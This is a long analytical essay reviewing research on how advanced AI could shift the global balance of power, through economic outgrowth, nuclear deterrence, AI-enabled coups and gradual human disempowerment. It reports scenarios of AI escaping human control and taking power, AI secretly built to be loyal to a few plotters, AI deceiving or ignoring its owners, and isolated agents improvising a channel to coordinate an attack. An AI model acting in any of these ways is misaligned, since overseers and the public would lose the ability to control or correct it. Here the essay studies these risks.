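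In an essay for Forethought, Davidson asks whether a country could gain a decisive advantage by outgrowing the rest of the world, without attacking anyone. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, one that starts eight times as large stays eight times as large. But AGI could let a country turn its output into more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as an economy got larger, so the largest would pull away. Davidson models this with the formula from the accelerating example above, using economic output in place of capability.

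Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc would need more than half to be sure of pulling ahead. Suppose it starts with 60 percent, does not trade with the others, and does not let them copy its technology. By Davidson's formula, its share of world output would reach 86 percent after 90 percent of the time to the point where the formula makes output infinite, and 98 percent after 99 percent of that time.

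The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could also reach that share alone. Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a comparable rise would bring the American share to about 70 percent.

No country can make everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries. Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third. But if output were doubling every year or faster, a government might consider that loss small compared with lasting dominance. Or it could threaten to cut off trade to get terms that let it keep pulling ahead.

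He finds it harder to answer the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Even if American companies had the best AI, most of the world's factories and workers would be elsewhere. An American AI might teach workers in a German factory to build better robots, and those robots would be in Germany. American companies would compete fiercely for such business. To stop them, their government would have to make the United States poorer in the short term and shut out friendly democracies.

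Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their chip controls against authoritarian countries. Members of such a bloc might hesitate, since a majority could later impose similar controls on the rest. He also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly, and if they are right, this process would not start.

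Space offers another route to dominance, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. But Davidson thinks space would help a country entrench its dominance more than achieve it, unless a modest lead allowed one country to claim almost everything.

### Whether rivals would catch up or intervene

Economic dominance would take time, even with very fast growth. Davidson estimates that output would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly all of it. Recently it has doubled about every 30 years. Today's leads of a few months would probably disappear long before one country became dominant, unless the leader used them to restrict its rivals' access to chips or stop its technology from spreading.

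Military dominance could come sooner, particularly through cyberattacks, which need no new factories, but it would have to be far more complete. A leader that disabled 99 percent of a rival's 300 nuclear warheads would still face three. The leader would need to find submarines and mobile launchers, destroy or disable nearly all of them at once, and be confident beforehand that this would work. Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence.

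This protection is not certain, because a superintelligence might find ways to defeat it that nobody has thought of. But the leader could not fully test those methods without alerting its rival, and it could lose several cities if it made a mistake, so a cautious government might not dare to use the technology even if it had it.

Rivals could also act before they fell too far behind, by sabotaging the leader's project, restricting materials it needs, or pooling their own chips. The economic route gives them more time to respond but less reason to attack at any particular moment, because each sale the leader refuses and each export rule it tightens is a small step. A fast military breakthrough leaves them less time, but they have strong reason to intervene if they see it coming.

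A company that broke away from an agreement would have to deal with its own government as well. Davidson thinks a single company could conceivably outgrow the world, though this is less likely than a country doing so. But the company's data centres would stand on some country's territory and use its electricity. Anthropic suspended two of its models when American export controls required it. To win outright, a company would have to gain enough power to defy such controls before officials understood what it had, or have officials on its side.

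## A few AI powers in balance, and one power in control

If nobody turns a lead into lasting dominance, several powers will have advanced AI at the same time. How safe that would be depends partly on who those powers are, because whoever owns the chips may not also hold the models, command the armed forces or make the law.

### Three ways to divide the power

Two rival states might each direct their own AI industry, and this outcome is probably the closest to the present world. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had about 15 percent, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*. Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party commands China's technology companies, but the American government has less control over American ones. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the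 use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. American forces were using Anthropic's model in operations in Iran at the time, so the government could punish the company but still depended on its product.

Several companies might instead come to rival governments. Private investment in AI in the United States passed $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 financial year. Segal warns that companies could cut weaker states off from computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or regulation. They have less leverage over a strong state, which can seize their data centres. But a strong state might hesitate to seize a company's data centres if its army relied on models that only that company could maintain.

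A wider group of states might also have comparable systems. The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea all hope for an advantage in some part of the industry, though Europe produced only three notable models in 2024, compared with 40 from the United States and 15 from China. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) suggests asking which capabilities a state controls, and at what cost. A country that rents access to a foreign model may have the same system as its supplier, but the supplier can withdraw access. Open-weight models avoid this problem, though running them still requires chips.

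| | Two rival states | Several companies | A wider group of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Each state directs the data centres on its territory | Companies own it, on land that governments control | Many countries have some, but a few firms supply the chips |
| Models | Companies build them and the state decides who may use them | Companies decide who may use them | States build their own or run open-weight ones |
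| Armed force | Two militaries, both with nuclear weapons | Governments have it, but may need the companies' models to use it | Many militaries, only some with nuclear weapons |
| Legal authority | Each state over its own industry | Governments make the law, but companies control access to their services | Each state at home |

Experts disagree about how widely AI capabilities will spread. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a 2026 survey with 362 responses, mostly from North America. 46 percent expected that only two or three actors would be able to build frontier AI in 2035, while 54 percent expected that dozens would. Only 10 percent gave an answer near the middle of the scale. More than 60 percent thought that nationalising a leading lab would concentrate capabilities, and more than 65 percent thought that a major open release would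 spread them.

### RAND's eight scenarios

The RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight futures. AGI development is spread across several actors in four of them and more centralised in the other four.

| Scenario | Development | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several actors | The United States and its allies pull ahead, and defence keeps pace with attack |
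| Cold War 2 | Several actors | The United States and China reach rough parity and compete for influence |
| The Wild Frontier | Several actors | AGI is cheap, and states lose power to companies, criminals and other groups |
| The Corked Bottle | Several actors | An accident leads to a treaty, which both great powers evade |
| The New '90s | Centralised | The US government controls AGI and decides who benefits |
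| Authoritarian Advantage | Centralised | AGI suits central control, and China gains influence |
| The AGI Coup | Centralised | AI systems escape human control and take power |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | Centralised | China fears permanent decline and takes drastic action, perhaps over Taiwan |

Pavel and colleagues drew on 26 interviews and chose scenarios for their impact rather than their likelihood, so their list is useful for comparing assumptions but not for estimating odds. If AGI stays expensive, only large companies and states can build it, as in Cold War 2. If it becomes cheap, the result may be the Wild Frontier. In the New '90s, AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, which leads the US government to take direct control of the technology instead of letting it spread.

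The New '90s scenario also requires everyone else to be more than a year behind in building AGI and several years behind in using it. Most estimates put the current American lead over China at well under a year, so Cold War 2 would require less change from today's situation. None of the eight scenarios leaves companies themselves in charge, although they own most of the computing power today.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, divides the American and Chinese pursuit of AGI into four phases: both states are pursuing it, one is on the cusp, one has it, and both have it. CNAS doesn't expect the state that has AGI in the third phase to dominate automatically, because it would still have to turn AGI into wealth, weapons or influence, and might fail. CNAS also recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it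 first. If that worked, the third phase would be short. The phases might also be hard to separate if nobody knew exactly when AGI had arrived.

### Whether each side could still retaliate

AI could affect four conditions that make a balance of power easier to keep: each side could retaliate even after the worst attack, defence is easier than attack, change is slow, and each side has reliable information about the other.

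In his chapter of the volume by Mitre and colleagues, Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He likens conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so how much a state cares about the outcome can matter as much as how strong it is. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AGI would not let one nuclear power conquer another.

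Fearon is confident that nuclear deterrents would survive superintelligence, largely because a disarming strike or a near-perfect missile defence would take so many uncertain steps. If an attack had 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9 percent of the time, they would all work only about 37 percent of the time. The defender could also add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or hide weapons near the attacker's ports.

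Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than impossible. The side building interceptors loses if each one costs $10 million and a missile costs $1 million, but it would win if AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million. A leading state might also be able to afford enough radar satellites and underwater drones to track every submarine.

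Pimpale's example works only if costs fall a hundredfold, but he predicts only a tenfold fall by the mid-2030s, which would leave the interceptor costing as much as the missile. Even a tenfold fall would be hard to achieve. At the two rocket companies he cites, the direct costs of products and launches make up 31 to 51 percent of spending, so total costs would fall only two- or threefold if AI made all their research and administration free. Pimpale expects these direct costs to fall as well, because design and testing account for most of the cost of many components.

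Submarines look safe from detection for now. Sanchez (2026) finds in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* that, of the technologies people worry about, only AI analysis of passive sonar can improve detection, and only gradually. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. These findings are strong evidence about known technologies but weaker evidence about what much faster research might produce.

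Pimpale expects a state that doubted its deterrent to build more weapons and to rely more on launching them as soon as its sensors report an attack. The state could then still retaliate, but a faulty sensor would be more likely to start a war.

### Whether attack gets easier

AI may favour defence in some kinds of conflict and attack in others. Fearon guesses that it would help defenders on land, because attackers have to cross open ground, which better targeting makes deadlier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology, and that AI could add to it.

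Biological attack matters most in a world with many AI powers. Two governments can deter each other from releasing a pathogen, since each knows whom to blame and has a population to protect. A small group with nothing to lose is much harder to deter. Fearon worries more about such groups than about war between great powers, though he hopes that governments will cooperate because they share an interest in stopping these groups.

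Cyber weapons could make war a little less likely if both sides had them. Fearon points out that a general who cannot tell whether an enemy has tampered with his equipment will be less confident that any complicated attack will work. But if only one side could tamper with the other's equipment, its attacks would become easier.

### Striking before a rival pulls ahead

A fast shift in power gives the declining side a reason to attack while it still can. In the Mushroom Cloud scenario, Pavel and colleagues compare China's position to that of Japan in 1941, when its leaders chose war with the United States over slow economic strangulation. They also note that China has two reasons for caution that Japan lacked, nuclear weapons and close trading ties with its rivals.

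Suppose a state expects to lose 50 units if its rival becomes dominant, and 15 units if it strikes the rival's data centres, including the risk of a wider war. If the strike would certainly work, it is worthwhile once the state thinks the rival is more than 30 percent likely to become dominant. If a secure nuclear deterrent cuts the loss from the rival's dominance to 20 units, the threshold rises to 75 percent. A secure deterrent therefore reduces the temptation to strike first, even if it does not slow the rival down.

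The decision to strike depends on what leaders believe, even if they are wrong. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises on how the US government should respond to AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

In his chapter of the same volume as Fearon's, Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, lists three ways to discourage such attacks. A state can protect its AI facilities, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals, for example by sharing technology. Threats work less well against sabotage, because the victim may not know who did it. Mueller also doubts that China would necessarily want to stop an American project. It might prefer to let the Americans do the expensive work, steal the results and then make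 better use of them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends focusing on resilience, so that the United States could survive the transition to AGI whoever reached it first.

It is less clear whether slowing down would make the balance safer. In another chapter of that volume, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI, when rivals can only guess at each other's capabilities, so a faster and more open race could be more stable. Miles Brundage replies in his chapter that speed makes developers cut corners. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open, but racing gives companies and governments strong reasons for secrecy, as Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment showed. A slower pace with inspections would reduce rivals' uncertainty without rushing developers.

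### Two powers or many

Political scientists have long argued about whether a bipolar world, with two great powers, is safer than a multipolar one, with three or more. In 1964 Kenneth Waltz argued that two is safer because each superpower knows who its rival is, watches it constantly and reacts to small changes before they become large. With more powers, in his view, alliances shift, and leaders can easily misjudge who will fight on whose side.

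Deutsch and Singer argued the opposite in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, published the same year. Two states that clash over one issue may need each other on another, which discourages them from letting any quarrel go too far. With several powers to watch, each state also has less attention to spare for any one rival.

With *n* powers, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs could go to war. That is 1 pair for two powers, 3 for three, 10 for five and 45 for ten. If each pair independently had a 1 percent chance of war every year, the chance of at least one war in 20 years would be 18 percent with two powers and 87 percent with five.

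But Deutsch and Singer argue that the risk for each pair would fall. If five powers divide their attention equally, each gives a quarter of it to each rival. If the risk for each pair also falls to a quarter, the ten pairs that five powers form are together still 2.5 times as dangerous as the single pair that two powers form. If a war requires hostile attention from both sides, so that the risk for each pair falls to a sixteenth, the total is only about 0.6 times as high as with two powers. We therefore can't settle the dispute by counting pairs. AI might weaken the argument about attention, because a government with enough AI analysts could watch every rival closely at once.

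Later evidence is mixed. In *International Subsystems* (1970), Michael Haas found that systems with many powers had more wars, while those with two had fewer but longer ones. In 1972 Singer and two colleagues found that concentrated power was associated with more war among the major powers in the nineteenth century, but less in the twentieth. Ted Hopf studied Europe from 1495 to 1559, when the number of leading powers fell to two, and found little change in the amount of war. He thought the balance between attack and defence explained it better.

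The long peace between the United States and the Soviet Union is the best-known evidence for Waltz's view. But it is a single case, and nuclear weapons may explain it better than the number of powers does. Athens and Sparta were also a pair of leading powers, as were Rome and Carthage, and both pairs fought devastating wars. The number of AI powers probably matters less than whether each can retaliate and whether a weaker one has reason to strike first.

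### One power in control

A single dominant power would have no rivals left to race, so no company could claim that it had to cut corners because a foreign competitor would. The dominant power could set one safety standard for every developer, inspect any data centre and take as long as it liked over the next system. Its dominance would also make a war between great powers very unlikely. This is the best argument for wanting one side to win, and it is strongest if building advanced AI is so dangerous that even one careless developer could cause a catastrophe.

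But a power that could enforce safety rules on everyone could enforce any other rule too. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice without anyone choosing that. Much would then depend on who controlled the project.

Even a democracy might not remain democratic. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. A coup in Moscow failed in August 1991 after special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this check in three ways. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to those leaders. Someone could secretly build such loyalty into systems that others then deployed. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to the AI that is best at hacking,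 strategy or weapons design.

Some researchers think heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officers are the most likely to plot an AI-enabled coup. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three routes to power. Plotters could turn an existing military against the government, build a private robot army, or, if they already held elected office, gradually dismantle the limits on it. A private army would need factories that a government could probably see. An elected leader would not need a new army and, in a state that directs its own AI industry, would already have authority over both the soldiers and the models.

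Other AI powers would not necessarily prevent a coup, and fear of a foreign rival could even provide an excuse for one. But the other powers would limit the damage to one country. If that country already dominated the world, the plotters would gain control of the world. According to a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, the plotters would also have to trust their AI systems with the use of force, while having few people left to control those systems.

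A dominant power would also have trouble noticing its own mistakes. Suppose every power has a 20 percent chance of adopting a disastrous policy. If one power controls the world, the whole world faces that 20 percent risk. With five independent powers, the chance that at least one makes the mistake rises to 67 percent, but the chance that all five do is only 0.03 percent, so a power that makes it can almost always learn from one that didn't. Several powers are therefore safer if mistakes stay local, as those in economic policy mostly do, but one power is safer if a single mistake can harm everyone, as the escape of a pathogen could.

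### Merging the Western projects

The same trade-off appears in the debate over combining the leading Western developers into a single project, probably under the US government. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) expect that a merger would reduce racing between Western companies. It could also make secrets easier to protect, since thieves would have fewer places to attack.

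The paper leaves open how a merger would affect the race with China. A faster merged project might gain a lead large enough to let it slow down later, or it might frighten China into speeding up. Bureaucracy could also make the merged project slower than the separate companies. Some critics of the paper expect a large slowdown and consider it the strongest argument for a merger. They also point out that every extra project is another chance for someone to build a system that nobody can control. However, projects that use similar methods may share the same faults, so closing some of them would reduce the risk by less than their number suggests.

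In their summary for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson call the overall effect of merging AI labs into one project very unclear. They tentatively guess that a merger would be bad because it would concentrate power, and they recommend working on better safeguards for either arrangement. Their worry about power seems well founded, because a merger would stop people from leaving one lab for another or comparing what rival labs report, as they can now. Someone who thought loss of control of AI much more likely than a coup could still reasonably prefer one project, especially if it moved slowly.

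### Whether a divided world would last

Deutsch and Singer thought two tightly opposed blocs were less stable than many powers, but that even a system of many powers would eventually destroy itself. If one great power dropped out every 50 years and no new one appeared, five would become one in about 200 years. A divided world therefore lasts longer if new powers can join. Open-weight models and copying make it easier for new AI powers to emerge, while scarce chips make it harder.

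Conquest is the least likely outcome among nuclear powers, as long as they can still retaliate. States without nuclear weapons would be much more exposed to an enemy with better AI, so they would have good reason to acquire them or find a protector. A world with many AI powers could therefore shrink to a few blocs. Power might also become less equal without any fighting. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a leader could make a temporary advantage permanent by filing huge numbers of patents, or by shaping international rules while it still had the influence.

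The powers could also merge their AI projects. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores how governments might build AGI together. One model is Intelsat, a satellite consortium that began in 1964 with the United States holding about 61 percent of the votes. Governments joined because they wanted the service and got some say in running it. Close American allies might accept similar terms for AGI, but China would be unlikely to join a project in which its main rival could outvote it.

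A negotiated division of power would require less of states, because each would keep its own AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes using controls built into chips to support two kinds of promise. States could promise that their AI development would not significantly change the balance of power, or they could let the balance shift but promise not to undermine each other's independence, particularly each other's nuclear deterrents. The second promise seems more realistic, since no state can know in advance how much its economy will gain from AI. It would also protect the independence that a weaker state most needs to keep.

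In the last chapter of the volume by Mitre and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies. Its members would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example by running it on different hardware, and companies that refused to comply could lose access to valuable markets. This could work with a handful of members, each of whom would gain from it. Countries outside the cartel would have to live under its rules without having had a say in them.

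## Many competing AI systems and the loss of human control

A balance between several AI powers might stop any one from ruling the others, but it would not guarantee that people stayed in charge of any of them. Companies, armies and ministries compete, and if those that hand decisions to AI do better, people could lose control of most of what matters to them without any state or AI system seizing it.

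Suppose that firms run by AI start with 10 percent of a market, which makes them one-ninth the size of all the other firms combined. If that ratio grows by 5 percent a year, AI-run firms reach half the market after about 45 years. If it grows by 50 percent a year, they reach half in about 5. This can happen even if no human-run firm switches to AI management. It would happen faster if managers copied their more successful rivals, as companies do in Han and colleagues' race model.

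The ratio could also stop growing, for example if AI-run firms were better at only some kinds of work. Much of the disagreement is about how large their advantage would be, how long it would last, and whether anyone could take it away.

### Firms that trade mainly with one another

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes an extreme case. In its main story, software companies sell a tool that helps managers make more profitable decisions, and managers soon find that it can do almost their whole job. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as construction, materials and utilities, make deals with one another faster than people can. They eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside, and replace nearly all their workers, who receive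 generous payoffs.

At first people have little to complain about, because goods are cheap and plentiful. The companies switch to digital currencies, so regulators can no longer trace their payments, and harm is hard to prove in court while consumers are doing so well. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are not serving humanity, their factories are too well defended, and too necessary, to shut down. The companies then gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

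In other versions, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate to keep up, and countries with strict rules either relax them or decline. The story ends the same way each time because the pressure to produce more remains, whoever takes each step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, who will get there even if one of them wanders off for a while. He counts AI companies' race to lower their safety standards as another example. He therefore thinks that fixing one AI system or company would not be enough, and that someone would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

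This story is hard to reconcile with AI systems that do what their owners want. A loyal AI chief executive would warn the board that the company was helping to make the planet uninhabitable, and loyal AI advisers would warn governments. The United States, its allies and China produce most of the world's output, so a few governments could stop the process if they agreed to. On this view, the danger comes from AI that deceives or ignores its owners, and competition matters mainly because it gives companies a reason to use such AI too soon.

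A warning helps only if someone can act on it. A board might learn that consulting regularly with its AI protects shareholders' interests but makes the company slower than its rivals. If it expects rival boards to skip these consultations, it may tell the AI to carry on alone, and a loyal AI would obey. *Pacing the Frontier* warned about competitive pressure, and its signers' companies still have no agreement on pace. Small errors could also compound. If each of 100 successive delegations preserved 99 percent of what the owners wanted, only about 37 percent would remain at the end, unless somebody made corrections along the way.

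Loyal AI would still make extinction much less likely, because every powerful government would want to avoid it. Loyal AI would help less against slower losses that benefit some powerful people.

### The economy, culture and the state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is about these slower losses. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems have always needed people to work, think and fight. If AI did all three better and more cheaply, that need would disappear.

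Workers in the United States have received about 60 percent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of it. People earn money by being useful and spend it on what they want, so companies produce those things. If AI did the work, most people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to serve them. Firms that insisted on human approval would be slower than those that did not. People might also stop learning skills they expected AI to take over, which would make employers even more likely to use AI.

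People could remain well off but lose their influence as a growing share of the economy went to building and running AI for purposes that meant nothing to them. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, leaving some people unable to afford necessities during an economic boom.

Culture has also depended on people to spread it, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems produced and passed on much of our culture, a harmful idea could outlive the communities it damaged. Kulveit and colleagues give a mild example of machines helping to spread an idea. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile persona called Sydney. People posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out a similar persona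 in other companies' models.

Governments need citizens to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials. States that live on oil revenue can more easily ignore their citizens, and a state that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same. Automated armies, which could make coups easier, would also give governments less reason to fear protests. AI might draft laws too complex for citizens to understand without its help. Elections could continue while politicians mostly approved what their AI systems recommended.

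Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may not keep each other in check. A government can regulate companies, but companies can also use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Some remedies would only shift the problem from one system to another. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would come to rely on the government at a time when it no longer needed them.

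There is little direct evidence about this yet. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. It found a severe risk in fewer than one in a thousand, although the risk became more common over time. The paper predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against independent AI agents. If such teams won because they were efficient, but their work no longer reflected human values, much important work could stop reflecting those values too. Chat records cannot show whether whole institutions are drifting away from human values, so Kulveit and colleagues suggest also tracking AI's share of national output and of major corporate decisions.

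*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to take them back. Permanent disempowerment requires that people lose their influence and have no realistic way to restore it, which is much harder to establish than delegation.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. The objection is reasonable because advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries, and severe social disruption could cut them off. The objection would be weaker if AI could already run those supply chains by itself.

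### Wages when minds can be copied

Two centuries of automation have raised average wages, but Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that AI could lower them. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left others to people, but AI might be able to do nearly every task.

Bostrom uses horses to make a similar point in the chapter of *Superintelligence* on multipolar scenarios. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and about 2 million by the early 1950s, after tractors and cars took over their work. If machines could replace people in the same way and governments did not intervene, wages would fall to about the cost of the machines, which might be less than a person needs to live. Unlike horses, people can own capital, and those who did could become much richer.

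The economist Robin Hanson describes such a world in detail in *The Age of Em*, a 2016 book about computer emulations of human brains, or "ems". He told Gizmodo that an em's wage would fall to the cost of its hardware, plus a share of its training costs, plus whatever it took to get two productive ems to compete for the job. If $1 million of training produced a million workers, it would add only $1 per worker, so if hardware cost $2,000 a year, a person who needed $10,000 a year to live could not compete.

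Most ems would therefore earn barely enough to keep running and would spend most of their time working. Employers would copy whole teams, and most copies would exist only for one short task. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* describes clans of billions of ems, all descended from about 1,000 people, in an economy that doubles at least once a month. After two years of monthly doubling, output would be almost 17 million times as large. Savings of $1,000 that grew at the same rate would become almost $17 billion, but a person without savings would have no wealth and no wage.

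A critical review by Econlib (2016) says that Hanson's scenario sounds frightening but would bring biological humans immense prosperity. The review also accepts the economics behind the scenario. Malthus's theory that population growth pushes wages down to subsistence has failed for humans for centuries, but it might apply to minds that can multiply like software. The review's main criticism is that ems might be much less like ordinary people than Hanson imagines, because employers would probably copy humble workaholics with little personal life.

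Competition favours productive minds whether or not they can enjoy anything, and Bostrom worries that the workers in such an economy might not be conscious. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to his chapter, discusses this possibility, in which a rich and complex civilisation would contain nobody to benefit from it.

### Staying rich without working

People who owned shares, land or data centres could live well without wages and spend some of their income without their share of the economy shrinking much. Suppose one investor reinvests 95 percent of their returns while everyone else reinvests 99 percent. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the investor's share of it has fallen by just under a third, but they are nearly 7,000 times as rich as before. Owners who cared about human welfare would therefore not quickly lose out to owners who cared only about growth.

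But most people own little. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 if everyone has the same amount to 1 if one person has everything. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites US coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. In the paper's model, once AI can do every essential job, hardware such as chips and robots becomes the scarce resource, and nearly all income eventually goes to its owners.

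They therefore favour giving everyone an unsellable stake in capital, or taxing capital to pay everyone an income. A tax on AI services would help at first but eventually raise very little, because the software's share of income would shrink towards zero. Countries would have to coordinate any of these policies to stop owners from moving their capital abroad.

These remedies assume that people still own the capital. Growiec and colleagues also consider AI systems that control and invest their own earnings. The AI-owned part of the economy would grow faster, so the human share would shrink towards nothing even if AI systems respected everyone's property. AI systems might acquire their first assets legally. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on corporations run by AI, suggests that the human owner of a successful AI-run corporation might rationally pay its AI systems by letting them use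 some of the corporation's assets for their own goals. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models the point at which automation can finance its own growth without savings from human wages. Beyond that point, something like Critch's production web would no longer need human workers even as a source of investment.

Wealth does not guarantee power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of English aristocrats, who owned much of the land at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. But many stayed comfortable because the courts and police kept protecting their property. Today's owners could not be sure of the same protection if AI ran the courts and police.

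### Many services instead of many rivals

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) doubts that advanced AI has to consist of independent agents that compete with people. He expects it to take the form of many specialised services, such as translation, engineering design and the development of new services. Agents would be one kind of product among many, and people could get superhuman results without them. A person could order a design from one service, use others to find its faults, and then decide whether to build it.

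Drexler argues that competition gives organisations little incentive to hand their strategic decisions to AI. He thinks people can check and guide the work without slowing basic research, and that collusion between AI systems is easy to disrupt. He also devotes a chapter to the "ample risks" of AI services, which could empower criminals, become addictive or help someone build a dangerous agent. He still held the central idea in a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity".

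Drexler shows that people could get most of the benefits of AI without giving up control, but he doesn't show that they will choose to. Companies already sell agents, including the personal assistant that OpenAI launched on the day of the White House accord. Strategic decisions are also hard to separate from routine ones. A board that sets the strategy once a year has little control over a company whose AI makes a million hiring and purchasing decisions in between.

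How soon AI could run whole companies depends partly on how well AI agents work together. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models firms whose output depends on their workers' skills and on how well they coordinate. In the paper's main example, if the average coordination score is *c*, the most productive size for a firm is 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1 workers. That is 6 workers at a score of 0.75 and 34 at 0.95. At a score of 1 or above, the most productive size has no limit, and a single AI firm can take over a large enough market.

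The model also shows why AI that outperforms the average person might not outperform a company. A coder who scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing has an overall competence of only 1.8, because each firm needs both skills. A writer with the opposite scores also gets 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of coders and writers gets 5.

In one version of the model, AI gets better at its tasks, and a firm that employs both people and AI gradually cuts its human specialists from 4.58 (the model allows fractions of a worker) to 0. In another, AI gets better at coordination until AI-only firms become cheaper than human ones, and the number of employed specialists falls from 12 to 0 at once. Imas and colleagues stress that these are not forecasts. But if real markets work like the second version, AI-run firms could have a tiny share of the market for years and then suddenly take nearly all of it, unlike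 in the example of steady growth.

Imas and colleagues think that today's AI coordinates poorly, and that this helps explain why it has not yet transformed the economy. They cite 2025 research in which teams of AI agents failed at 41 to 87 percent of their tasks. In July 2026, however, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other improvised a message board and organised the attack on Hugging Face, though they did not coordinate well enough to do the work their developers had set them.

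### What governments could do

Governments have often restrained profitable businesses, for example by limiting child labour and working hours or phasing out CFCs. They could also require human approval for critical decisions or restrict AI systems' right to own property. Kulveit and colleagues suggest both, along with AI delegates that would represent people's interests at the speed of AI. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it. Countries that adopted such rules could also fall behind those that did not. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

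Earlier reformers also had leverage that people might lose. Workers could strike for shorter hours because employers needed them, and governments needed their taxes and military service. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores whether AGI could concentrate the global economy and break democratic institutions, though it treats this as an unlikely extreme. If there is a real chance of this, governments should set limits while people still have that leverage.

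### How an early race makes this harder

An early race would leave governments less time to act. Suppose a government takes 10 years to recognise a problem, pass a law and enforce it. In the market example, AI-run firms would by then have grown from 10 percent of the market to about 15 percent if their relative size rose by 5 percent a year, but to about 87 percent if it rose by 50 percent a year. At the faster rate, the law would have to change how most of the market already worked, against the wishes of its largest companies, rather than set terms for a small part of it.

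AI developers are among the first to feel this pressure. A lab that insisted on careful human review of all the code its models write could fall behind one that did not. Developers in a race also have less time to find out whether a model is loyal to its users before other companies start to rely on it. If those companies then dismiss the people who used to do the work, they will find it hard to return to human workers when a fault appears in the model.

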